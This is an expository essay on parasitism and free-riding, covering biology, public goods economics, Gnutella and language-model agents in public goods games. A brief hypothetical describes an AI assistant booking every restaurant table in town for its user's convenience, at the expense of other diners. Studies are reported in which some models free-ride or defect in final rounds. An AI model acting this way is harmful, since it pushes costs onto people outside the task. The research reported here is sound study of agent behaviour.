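# Parasitism and Free-Riding Among Agents: How Some Take Value Without Contributing, and How to Detect It

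## What makes an agent a parasite

A parasite is an agent that gains from others and leaves them worse off than they would be without it. An agent is anything that acts and receives payoffs in a shared system, such as a cell, a person, a firm, or a program. The agent or group from which a parasite takes value is its host. The word "parasite" comes from the Greek for someone who eats at another's table, and biologists borrowed it for organisms that live off other organisms. Economists study a closely related behavior, free-riding, in which an agent enjoys a shared good without contributing to it. Parasitism and free-riding occur wherever agents produce something together.

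The great spotted cuckoo is a clear example of a parasite. It lays its eggs in the nests of magpies and carrion crows, which then feed its chicks. The cuckoo chicks do not throw the host's young out of the nest, but they compete with them for food, and the host chicks that lose out usually starve within days of hatching. *Great spotted cuckoo nestlings have no antipredatory effect* (Soler, de Neve and colleagues, 2017) reports that a magpie nest fledges 3.6 magpies on average without a cuckoo and 0.7 with one.

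### The with-and-without test

The magpie figures suggest a general test: compare the group with the agent in it and the same group with the agent taken out. Let v be the agent's own payoff and W the summed payoff of everyone else. The agent is parasitic on the group if both of these hold:

v (in the group) > v (outside it)

W (without the agent) > W (with the agent)

Payoff means whatever counts as success in the system, such as surviving young, money, or copies of a gene. For the magpies, the second line is 3.6 > 0.7, so the damage is 2.9 young. The first line holds because the cuckoo has no nest of its own to raise chicks in.

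The two lines together sort out most of the relations that people confuse with parasitism.

| Relation | Does the agent gain from the others' presence? | How do the others fare if it leaves? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitism | Yes | Better | A cuckoo chick in a magpie nest |
| Predation | Yes | Better | A hawk and the songbirds it eats |
| Competition | No | Better | Two bakeries on one street |
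| Free-riding on a good that does not run out | Yes | The same | A ship that steers by a lighthouse it does not pay for |
| Commensalism | Yes | The same | A bird that nests in a tree |
| Mutual benefit | Yes | Worse | A bee and the flowers it pollinates |

Each bakery would sell more if the other closed, so the second inequality holds for both, but the first fails because neither lives off the other. If customers count as part of the group, the second usually fails too, because they lose a choice of bread when a bakery closes. Predation is harder to distinguish from parasitism, because a hawk satisfies both inequalities. The difference is that a predator kills its victim and moves on, while a parasite draws on a host that continues to live and produce, at least for a time. This distinction is a convention, and a virus that destroys its host cell within hours is a borderline case.

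An agent that benefits without contributing is a free-rider, but it is a parasite only if its presence leaves others worse off. A ship that uses a lighthouse without paying for it takes nothing from other ships, so it is not a parasite. In a public goods game, players pay into a pot that grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally. A player who pays in nothing still takes a share that would otherwise have gone to the others, so that free-rider is also a parasite.

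The lighthouse keeper may still feel that the ship ought to pay. The keeper is comparing the ship with one that pays, whereas the test compares it with no ship at all. The keeper's comparison is often the better one when places are limited. On a team with a fixed headcount, for example, an idle member who harms nobody still takes the place of someone who would have worked.

This calculation has two other weaknesses. Because W is a sum, an agent that ruins one member and enriches the rest can count as a benefactor. Removing agents one at a time is also misleading when they can substitute for each other. If two guards watch a door and either would be enough, removing one saves a wage without making the door less secure, so each guard looks like a parasite, even though removing both would leave the door unguarded. One way to address this is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal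 contribution over all the orders in which the group could assemble.

### Cheating, and why nobody has to intend it

Evolutionary biologists have a narrower term, cheating, which Ghoul, Griffin and West (2014) set out to define formally in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*. *The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) restates the definition. A cheat has a trait that benefits itself and harms a cooperator, because the cheat receives the benefits of cooperation in place of another cooperator. Cooperation is a trait that raises another individual's reproductive success and that evolved at least partly for that reason. A tapeworm is therefore a parasite but not a cheat, since its host's digestion did not evolve to benefit others.

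Ghoul and colleagues sort cheats by whether they can cooperate, whether they deceive, whether they exploit their own species or another, and whether they cheat always or only sometimes. Under a rival definition, a cheat must also descend from cooperators. A bird that lays an egg in the nest of another bird of its own species would then be a cheat, but a cuckoo would be only a parasite. The broader definition is easier to apply outside biology, where ancestry often has no clear counterpart.

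For microbes and viruses, Leeks and colleagues turn the definition into an experiment that compares how the suspected cheat and the cooperator grow apart and together. The cooperator should do better than the cheat when each grows alone, and the cheat should do better than the cooperator when they are mixed. As in the with-and-without test, the cooperator should also do worse in the mixture than it did alone.

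Poliovirus can be parasitized by defective versions of its own genome. The virus needs a protein shell around its genome to survive outside a cell and enter a new one, but genomes sometimes arise that have lost the genes for the shell. Shirogane, Rousseau and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental and mathematical insights*, engineered such a genome and put it into human cells, with and without the normal virus. Alone, the defective genome copied itself but did not end up in any shells. The normal virus alone produced nearly ten million infectious units per millilitre in nine hours; with four defective genomes to each normal one, that yield fell a hundredfold. A control strand that could not replicate had no such effect, so the mere presence of foreign genetic material did not cause the loss. The defective genome competed with the normal one for the cell's resources and then for the shells.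 In the fitted model, it was packed into shells about 2.2 times as readily as the normal genome.

An agent can be a parasite without intending to be. Motive may matter for blame, but it is not part of the two inequalities. Even strands of RNA can qualify, because, as Leeks and colleagues point out, a public goods game requires no decisions, only natural selection acting on variants that differ in how much they invest. A habit can qualify on the same terms. A chain letter, for example, "gains" in the sense that more copies of it exist, while its readers lose time.

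Calling a partner a cheater requires evidence of harm, which is often missing. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed partnerships between species that trade benefits, where biologists had long assumed that cheating was widespread. It found many poor partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them were cheaters. A partner that gives little may be weak or unlucky, and gain nothing by it. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* makes a similar distinction for a soil bacterium whose cells gather to form spores. A strain that makes few spores on its own is a defector, and it is a cheater only if it exploits a partner well enough to outdo that partner in a mixed group.

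### The verdict depends on the goal and the time span

The same cuckoo species that ruins magpie nests may help crows. In *Formal comment to Soler et al*, Canestrari, Bolopo and colleagues (2017) defend their earlier finding that crow nests in northern Spain were more likely to fledge at least one crow if they held a cuckoo chick. They suspect that a foul secretion, which the chicks release when grabbed, drives off predators. In their analysis, nests with cuckoos produce more crows than nests without when more than about 65% of nests fail in a year, and fewer when the failure rate is lower.

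Soler and colleagues tested for this protection in southern Spain by adding cuckoo hatchlings to some crow and magpie nests and removing them from other magpie nests. They found no protection for either host. Canestrari and colleagues reply that predators had raided only 7 of the 66 southern crow nests surveyed at the chick stage, too few for any protection to show. That seems a fair answer for the crows. For the magpies they need a further argument, that the main predators there are carrion crows, which the smell deters least. The mechanism is still disputed, but we can apply the test for parasitism without settling it. If cuckoos save more crows than they starve in that place over the years counted, they are not parasites of crows there.

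Spare capacity raises the same problem. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus (2017), in *Who needs 'lazy' workers?*, filmed 20 colonies of a small ant whose workers spent about 61% of their time motionless. They removed the most inactive fifth of the workers from some colonies. No other ants became idle in their place, and activity did not fall over the next two weeks. In colonies that lost their busiest fifth, activity was back to normal within a week, and the new top workers were mostly ants that had been idle or wandering about. The idle ants' role as a reserve therefore showed only when busy ants were lost. The experiment measured activity rather than survival or brood, so it shows that idle ants can step in, but not whether the reserve is worth the food it eats.

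Whether an agent counts as a parasite can depend on the period and the goal used to judge it. Suppose a reviewer takes up two hours of colleagues' time each week and once a year catches an error that would have wasted 300 hours of it. In 51 weeks out of 52, the colleagues would have been better off without the reviewer, but over the whole year the reviewer saves them a net 196 hours. If the only goal is the number of pages finished, the reviewer is a parasite over any period.

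Even a cheater that harms its neighbours may help the wider population. In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) modelled competing groups of cooperators and faster-breeding cheaters. In the model, a group splits in two when it fills up, and groups die at a fixed overall rate however many exist, so a population with few groups is at the greatest risk of dying out. Cheaters help groups fill and split quickly enough to escape that risk. Cooperators survived more often with cheaters around when a group's survival depended on how cooperative it was compared with other groups, but this link disappeared when survival depended only on the group's own make-up. Babajanyan and colleagues concede that the fixed death rate is an idealisation, though a simulated bacterial film without it gave the same main result.

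### How a parasite gets in

A strategy can spread even if it harms the group. Suppose the members of a large population meet in pairs, and each starts a meeting with 2 points. A producer spends its 2 points to give its partner 3. A taker accepts whatever its partner gives and gives nothing.

| | Partner produces | Partner takes |
|---|---|---|
| Producer ends with | 3 | 0 |
| Taker ends with | 5 | 2 |

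A player scores 2 points more by taking than by producing, whatever its partner does. Mutual taking is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both players would score more if both produced, but neither can bring that about alone.

A rare strategy invades when it spreads through a population that plays another strategy. Takers can invade a population of producers because a lone taker earns 5 while the producers earn 3. Producers can't invade a population of takers, since a lone producer earns 0 while the takers earn 2.

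The replicator equation gives the speed. It states that a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to that share and to how far the strategy's payoff exceeds the average. With x for the share of takers:

dx/dt = x × (taker's payoff − average payoff)

When takers make up a share x of the population, they earn 5 − 3x on average, producers earn 3 − 3x, and the population as a whole averages 3 − x. The equation becomes dx/dt = 2x(1 − x). Starting from 1%, takers reach half the population after about 2.3 units of time and 99% after about 4.6, where the unit depends on how fast payoffs turn into copies. Meanwhile, the average payoff falls from about 3 towards 2. Takers pass the with-and-without test throughout, because producers would earn 3 without them.

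Takers can also coexist with producers instead of replacing them. Suppose two takers fight when they meet, so that each ends with −1 instead of 2. Takers then earn 5 − 6x, which equals the producers' 3 − 3x when the takers' share, x, is two-thirds. Takers increase below that share and decline above it, so both types persist, each earning 1. This fits the general condition in *The evolution of manipulative cheating* that cheats and cooperators coexist only when something makes cheats do better when they are less common. The ability to invade doesn't show that a strategy is parasitic, since a strategy that helps everybody can invade too.

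Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argue in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* that evolving self-copying systems cannot stay free of parasites. A self-copying molecule carries a tag and the instructions for building a copier, which recognises the molecule by its tag. A mutant that loses some of the instructions but keeps the tag is shorter, so it is copied faster and spreads. This is a thought experiment, but simulations support it. In one of them, Tierra, parasites appeared among self-copying programs without anyone having planned them.

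### Why the question arises for AI agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it act and send messages. Several agents acting in one environment form a multi-agent system, whether or not they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what can go wrong in such systems at a time when groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare.

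Some examples easily pass the with-and-without test. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later, which is convenient for the user but bad for other diners. The stakes are low, but the assistant has removed the effort that used to keep people from doing this. Agents that share a single goal present a different problem, known as credit assignment. When several of them learn together, it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result, which makes it hard to identify an agent that does nothing useful.

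Hammond and colleagues also list selection pressures as a risk factor, since the way developers and users train and choose agents can favour bad behaviour. Software is easy to copy, and one trained model can run as millions of instances. The replicator equation applies loosely here, with developers doing the copying. If they keep the agents from high-scoring teams, they copy any idle members along with those that did the work.

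## Free-riding on a shared good

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not they helped produce it. Clean air and national defence are the usual examples. Since members can benefit without contributing, each has a reason to leave the work to the others, and the group may go without something all its members want. Economists study this problem with the public goods game.

### The linear public goods game

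Each of N players receives e tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by m and divides it equally among all N players. A player who contributes c tokens, in a group that contributes C tokens altogether, ends with

payoff = e − c + (m × C) / N

Economists have long used this formula with people, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) uses it to test language models. The game is linear because each token added to the pot raises everyone's payoff by the same amount, however many tokens it already holds.

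Each token a player contributes grows to m tokens, which are split equally among the N players, so the contributor gets back m/N. If m is smaller than N, the contributor loses 1 − m/N tokens whatever the others do. Every player therefore does best by contributing nothing, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But the group turns each contributed token into m, so it gains if m is greater than 1. Private and common interest conflict only when m is between 1 and N. If m is below 1, contributing leaves the group with fewer tokens, and if m is above N, a player gains from contributing even if nobody else does.

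Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. A contributed token returns 0.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 on it and the other three gain 0.4 each.

| Situation | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 32 | – |
| Three contribute, one free-rides | 24 | 44 |
| Two contribute, two free-ride | 16 | 36 |
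| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |
| The three contributors play without the free-rider | 32 | – |

Contributors still do better with one free-rider than if nobody had contributed, but with two they end with 16 tokens, fewer than the 20 they started with.

The last row gives the with-and-without test. Three contributors on their own turn 60 tokens into 96 and take 32 each, so each loses 8 when the free-rider joins. Together they lose 24 tokens, and the free-rider gains 24 over the 20 it would have had alone. Its arrival therefore only moves tokens from the contributors to itself, but its refusal to contribute reduces the four players' total from 128 tokens to 116.

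The loss of 8 tokens depends on the rule that players divide the pot. If each contributed token were instead worth 0.4 to every player, however many there were, the three contributors would end with 24 each whether or not the fourth player was there. The fourth would then do them no harm, like the ship that steers by the lighthouse.

### Samuelson and the problem of hidden wants

Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954. As Hammond explains in *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson separated private goods from "collective consumption goods", which many people can enjoy at the same time without leaving less for each other. A loaf of bread is worth producing if one buyer values it at more than it costs. Because everyone enjoys the same unit of a collective good, it is worth producing if its total value to all of them exceeds its cost.

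Suppose a street lamp costs 90 and three neighbours value it at 50, 40 and 30. Together they value it at 120, so they should buy it, although none of them would buy it alone. They agree to share the cost in proportion to what each says the lamp is worth to them. The third neighbour can now claim not to want it. The other two still value it at 90, which covers the cost, and the third gets the light for nothing. But the other two can reason the same way, and if all three understate the lamp's value to them, it can seem not worth buying.

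Samuelson concluded that no decentralised price system could determine the right amount of a shared good, because each person gains by giving "false signals" about how much they want it. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes that phrase from his article. Markets for bread do not have this problem, since a customer who pretends not to want bread doesn't get any.

The economist Stephen Enke objected that most of what governments provide does not fit Samuelson's definition of a public good. Roads and hospitals get crowded, so one person's use leaves less for others. Samuelson accepted that his model described an extreme case and that most real goods were a mix of public and private. A free-rider's use of a good harms other users only when the good is crowded.

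Whether a group can shut out people who don't pay depends on technology and cost, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. For instance, anyone with an aerial can receive a television broadcast, but a cable company can charge its viewers.

### Olson and the size of the group

Mancur Olson extended the argument to politics in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group would not organise to pursue a common interest, though political scientists had mostly assumed they would. Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer benefits from the tariff with or without paying dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes.

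Group size matters in this argument for two reasons. First, when identical members share a benefit, each gets a tenth of what their own effort produces in a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Second, members of a small group can bargain because each notices when another stops contributing. In a very large group, one person's withdrawal has no visible effect, so nobody has a reason to negotiate over it. David Hume made much the same point in the eighteenth century, observing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot.

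Olson recognised that some large groups do organise. They usually depend on what he called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. A trade union uses one when it makes membership a condition of employment. A group can also obtain a good if one member wants it enough to provide it alone. The others then have no reason to contribute, and Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

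The argument that larger groups weaken the incentive to contribute assumes that more people must share a fixed benefit. In a public goods game with the multiplier fixed at 1.6, a contributor's return on each token then falls from 0.4 in a group of four to 0.016 in a group of a hundred. If each person's benefit stays the same as the group grows, the return stays at 0.4 and group size doesn't affect the individual's choice.

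Oliver and Marwell (1988) criticize Olson's claim in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, arguing that it clearly holds only if the cost of the good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. In their example, members of a university department may buy computer terminals with their research grants, provided everyone can use them. Ten people need five terminals and a hundred need fifty. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in the small department, so buying one is worthwhile only if the buyer values full access at more than $5,000. In the large department, the figure is $50,000.

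Many goods cost the same however many people use them. Lobbying for a tax exemption, for example, may take as much work for one company as for a thousand. Larger groups have an advantage in providing such goods because they are more likely to include somebody willing to pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred has the interest and the money to connect a whole site to an international network. The chance that a site of n users includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten users, 63% for a hundred, and almost 100% for a thousand.

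A larger group may even need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell consider a $125 program for a group whose members would give $5 each on average. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people. If willingness to give follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 are enough. In a group of 10,000, it takes only 16, because a larger group has more unusually generous members. A larger group doesn't help if the good is so expensive that nobody can or will pay for it.

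Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, found another exception, for groups that lobby against each other. If the burden of lobbying on each person rises at least as fast as the square of their effort, larger groups are more effective even when they must divide the prize among their members. This is because a large group can spread the work so that each member makes only a small, easy effort. Olson's claim therefore seems to hold for goods that members must divide and that cost more to provide for more people, but not as a general law about large groups.

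### What people do in the game

Groups usually start with fairly high contributions instead of playing the equilibrium, and their contributions decline as they repeat the game. Experimenters can also separate the number of players from the return each player gets on a token, which Olson's argument combines.

Isaac and Walker (1988) found in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* that larger groups do worse when the return falls as the group grows. But Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, held the return constant across groups of 4 to 100 people and got a different result. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible outcome than groups of 4 and 10 when each token returned 0.3 to its contributor. At a return of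 0.75, size had no significant effect.

A low return does not always stop people from contributing. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2018) tested groups of up to 100 in which one person's contribution had almost no effect, and they still provided the good much as small groups did. This counts against Olson's prediction about behaviour, but not against the calculation behind it, because a contributor would still have earned more by keeping the tokens.

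### When contributors and free-riders coexist

In the linear game, a free-rider's payoff exceeds a contributor's by the same amount whatever the others do, so contributors die out in randomly formed groups, as producers do among takers. Both types can persist only if free-riding loses its advantage as it becomes more common, which happened with taking once takers fought each other.

This can happen if the benefit levels off. *Why humans might help strangers* describes the snowdrift game, in which snow blocks the road between two drivers. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather clear it alone than stay stuck. Suppose each driver gains 4 points for getting home and loses 2 for clearing the road alone, or 1 if both dig.

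| | Other driver digs | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who digs gets | 3 | 2 |
| Driver who waits gets | 4 | 0 |

A driver does better to wait if the other digs and to dig if the other waits. In a large population where a share x of drivers dig, a digger earns 2 + x on average and a waiter earns 4x. These are equal when x is two-thirds, so diggers become more common below that share and less common above it. Waiting earns more above that share because one digger is enough to open the road, so a second adds nothing to the benefit.

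In the two-driver case, diggers coexist with free-riders because a driver's own digging makes a large difference to that driver. In a population of millions, one contributor's effect on the shared good is negligible, so a contributor needs to keep some of the benefit for itself. If this private share is always worth more than what the contributor gives up to produce the good, everyone will contribute, and if it is always worth less, nobody will. Contributors and free-riders coexist when the share is worth more than that sacrifice while the good is scarce, but less once the good is plentiful.

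Baker's yeast meets this condition. It prefers to eat glucose and fructose, but it can also live on sucrose (table sugar) by making an enzyme called invertase, which splits sucrose into those two simpler sugars. This happens near the cell wall, where a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it releases and the rest drift away to its neighbours. In 2009, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden created strains that avoid the burden of making invertase, and grew them in competition with producers. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that in most cases the mixture settled at a point where both producers and non-producers survived.

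A small calculation shows how 1% can be enough. Let x be the share of cells that make the enzyme, and let 1 be the amount of sugar each cell would get if they all did. A non-producer gets 0.99x and a producer gets 0.99x + 0.01. Suppose making the enzyme reduces a cell's growth by 0.02. If growth before that reduction equals the sugar a cell gets, a producer grows 0.01 less than a non-producer, whatever the value of x.

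Now suppose growth equals the square root of the sugar, so that the first bit of food matters most. When producers are rare, the extra 0.01 of sugar raises a producer's growth from almost nothing to about 0.1, which is five times the growth it loses by producing. When nearly every cell produces, the same extra sugar adds only 0.005, a quarter of that loss. The two types grow equally fast when about 6% of the cells are producers. The size of the loss and the square root are invented, but the example shows that a tiny private share can keep producers alive if extra food helps hungry cells more.

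The group may still do poorly. In this example, every cell grows at a rate of 0.24 once the two types balance, compared with 0.98 if all of them produced. A larger private share helps the producers. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, a 2024 experiment with yeast, found this effect.

The calculation also assumes that every extra producer helps the group, which may be wrong for real yeast. About a tenth of yeast strains do not secrete invertase (Meadows 2010, *The Upside of Slackers*). MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a mixture of producers and non-producers could grow to a larger population than producers alone. Up to the proportion that gives the largest population, non-producers save the resources needed to make the enzyme without making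 the population smaller, so they are not parasites of the group if success is measured by total yield.

### Who shares with whom

Contributors can also do well if they are mostly grouped with each other. Let r be the probability that a contributor's groupmate is a contributor, minus the same probability for a free-rider's groupmate. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor loses 0.6 on each token it contributes but can expect to receive 3 × 0.4 × r more from its groupmates than a free-rider does. Contributors therefore come out ahead if r is greater than one-half. When r is 1, every group has only one type, and contributors end with 32 tokens each while free-riders end with 20.

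A team from Edinburgh and Bath tested this idea in 2004 with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with cystic fibrosis. When iron is scarce, the bacterium releases molecules called siderophores, which bind iron so that cells can absorb it. Any nearby cell can take up this iron, including a mutant that makes none of the main siderophore. The team first checked that the mutant was exploiting the producers. When iron was plentiful, the mutant outgrew the producers, which showed that making siderophores slows growth. When iron was scarce, the mutant grew to higher densities with producers than without them.

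In the main experiment, each population began with equal numbers of producers and mutants, spread over 12 test tubes. In some populations, every tube started from one clone, so producers shared only with producers. In the others, every tube started from two clones, which could be of different types. After a day of growth, the team started a new set of tubes with cells from the old ones. For half of the populations, they pooled all the tubes first, so tubes that had grown well supplied more of the next generation. For the other half, they took the same number of colonies from every tube. They ran four populations under each of the four combinations of conditions for six rounds, or about 42 generations.

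Producers did better when tubes started from one clone and when the team pooled the tubes, but they became significantly more common only with both. The mutants increased under two of the other three combinations, and there was no significant change under the third. The two conditions and their interaction accounted for 94% of the variation in how common producers were. Pooling matters because a tube full of producers grows well, but that growth doesn't help them if every tube passes on the same number of cells. In the token game, it would be as if groups of contributors earned 32 each but had to leave the same number of descendants as groups that earned 20.

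Such grouping can also let cooperators and cheats coexist. Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues, in *Frequency dependence and cooperation*, showed in theory that microbial cheats can do better when they are rarer, if the population is divided into sufficiently distinct groups or if more cooperation makes the whole population grow faster. Without conditions like these, under the standard theory, a cheat's advantage does not depend on how common cheats are.

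### Counting free-riders on Gnutella

Gnutella was an early network for sharing music and other files directly between computers, with no central server. Users could download files without offering any. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) measured how many did. They modified a Gnutella program to record the messages that passed through it, and ran it for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000. After removing computers with ambiguous network addresses, they had 33,335 computers offering about 3.1 million files.

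Of these computers, 66% shared no files, and the top 1% offered 37% of the files. Adar and Huberman estimated that nearly 70% were free-riders, after allowing for computers that offered files from behind firewalls that could block a transfer. In a separate sample of 11,585 computers that did share files, 63% never answered a search during the measurement, while the top 1% gave nearly half of the answers. The number of files a computer offered had almost no relation to how many searches it could answer.

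These figures show how unequal the contributions were, but not how much the non-contributors took. Gnutella hid the origin of each search, so Adar and Huberman could not count each user's downloads. A computer with no files to share might have belonged to a heavy downloader or to someone who had just installed the program. By the definition used here, only the heavy downloader is a free-rider. Computers that shared no files could also contribute something by passing on other users' searches.

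The harm is even harder to judge from a count. Copying a song does not use it up, so a download from an idle computer has almost no effect on other users. At a busy hour, the same download can take one of a limited number of connections and make someone else wait. Adar and Huberman argued that free-riders would overload the few computers that supplied most files. They also pointed out that a search could travel only a limited number of steps, so computers with nothing to offer could push useful ones out of reach. Both effects are plausible, but the study did not measure waiting times or failed searches with and without the free-riders.

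Later studies left open how much free-riding harms peer-to-peer networks. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* used mathematical models to show that such networks can work well despite a great deal of free-riding. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated the figures from 2000 and reported that the network's overall performance was getting worse. But the users and the software also changed over those five years, so the decline could have had other causes. To measure the harm done by free-riders, a researcher would have to vary their number while holding constant the demand from other users and the capacity of the sharing computers, then compare how long those other users waited for their files.

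## Language-model agents in public goods games

Researchers have tested language models in the same public goods games as people. People usually contribute less as the rounds go on, but language models vary widely. Under identical rules, some contribute nearly everything throughout and others keep nearly everything.

### Seven agents and two kinds of group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, chose one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it. In one group, members had 20 more tokens, which they could then keep or spend on rewarding or penalising each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the receiver one token, while each token spent on a penalty took away three.

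Each of the seven agents would earn 52 tokens a round if they all contributed everything, and 40 if none of them contributed. The agents could not send messages. They saw what the others had done in the last five rounds, but the agents' labels changed every round, so they could not build a relationship with a particular partner. The researchers counted an agent as free-riding in any round when it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

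| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
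| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The first four models answer directly, while the o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All four direct models maintained their contributions. The contributions of o1-mini collapsed towards zero, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing tokens and keeping them. At low and medium effort, o3-mini settled at around 10 tokens whatever the others did. The figures are averages of five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which were run only once each because of the cost.

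Every group consisted of copies of one model, so o1-mini never had a generous partner to free-ride on. Its agents mostly failed to produce a shared good, and they earned slightly less than the 40 tokens they would have had if they had all done nothing. The experiment measures how willing a model is to contribute among its own copies, not how much it would take from others.

### Rewards, penalties and stated reasons

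The game is based on an experiment with people that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006. Their players contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama-3.3-70B. People also moved into the group with sanctions over time, and about 93% had chosen it by the final rounds. People gave 1.66 penalties for every reward, but every model gave more rewards than penalties, and GPT-4o gave almost no penalties.

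This affects payoffs because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a penalty destroys four. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so agents that contribute 12.6 tokens on average, as o3-mini did at high effort, should earn roughly 47.5 a round. They earned 37.0, so each must have lost about 10 tokens a round to penalties. They would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama-3.3-70B but earned more because it lost almost nothing to penalties.

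The threat of penalties probably didn't keep Llama's contributions high. When the researchers reduced a penalty's damage to one token, or tripled the number of tokens needed to impose it, Llama still contributed more than 90% of its tokens. They ran each variation only once.

Each agent also wrote a reason for every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the reasons into 15 types. The models that kept cooperating gave a cooperative argument for 92% of their contributions, and o1-mini did so for 28%. o1-mini appealed to the Nash equilibrium or similar ideas in 36% of cases and to the advantage of free-riding in 28%. The cooperative models almost never mentioned that advantage.

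The cooperative models still referred to their own earnings most of the time. In one example, Llama contributed everything to raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". But contributing directly lowers Llama's payoff, because in a group of seven each token returns only 0.23 of its value to the contributor. Contributing everything can increase its payoff only if the others reward it, a possibility Llama also mentioned. Some of the generosity may therefore come from misunderstanding the rules.

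### What newer models do

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, spring 2026) reports tests of 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 games. Its measure of cooperation pools ten of these games, only three of which are public goods games, so it is a rough guide to how a model behaves in that setting.

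GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of its choices, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5%. Cooperation was easier to predict from a model's developer than from its size or generation. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

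Models that had looked similar in earlier rounds diverged in the last one. The prompt specified ten rounds, so a player could defect in the tenth without facing retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

These rates depend partly on the partners. Sixteen models, most of them small, played each other as well as fixed strategies. The nine larger ones played only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and faced each strategy once per game. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 5% after its partner had defected, so its overall rate would be much lower among free-riders. GPT-5 Nano's rate depends less on its partners, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after a partner had cooperated.

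Llama-3.3-70B, the most generous model in the game with sanctions, did poorly here, so a good record in one set of games evidently doesn't guarantee one in another. It cooperated in 14% of rounds after a partner had cooperated and in 22% after a partner had defected, whereas a sensible strategy would cooperate more often after cooperation.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when users can copy the agents that earn the most. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with one of two attitudes, putting either the agent's own interest or the group's first, and then to code each strategy. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep or contribute one unit, and contributions doubled before the group shared them. The researchers then simulated 512 users, who tended to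 switch to a model and an attitude that earned more than their own.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with group-minded agents at the end | 40% | 11% |
| Share of the possible gain that groups achieved | 65% | 4% |

Group size has two effects here. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of contributors by chance, and such groups do well, as did the test tubes that started from a single bacterial clone. The simulation does not separate the two effects.

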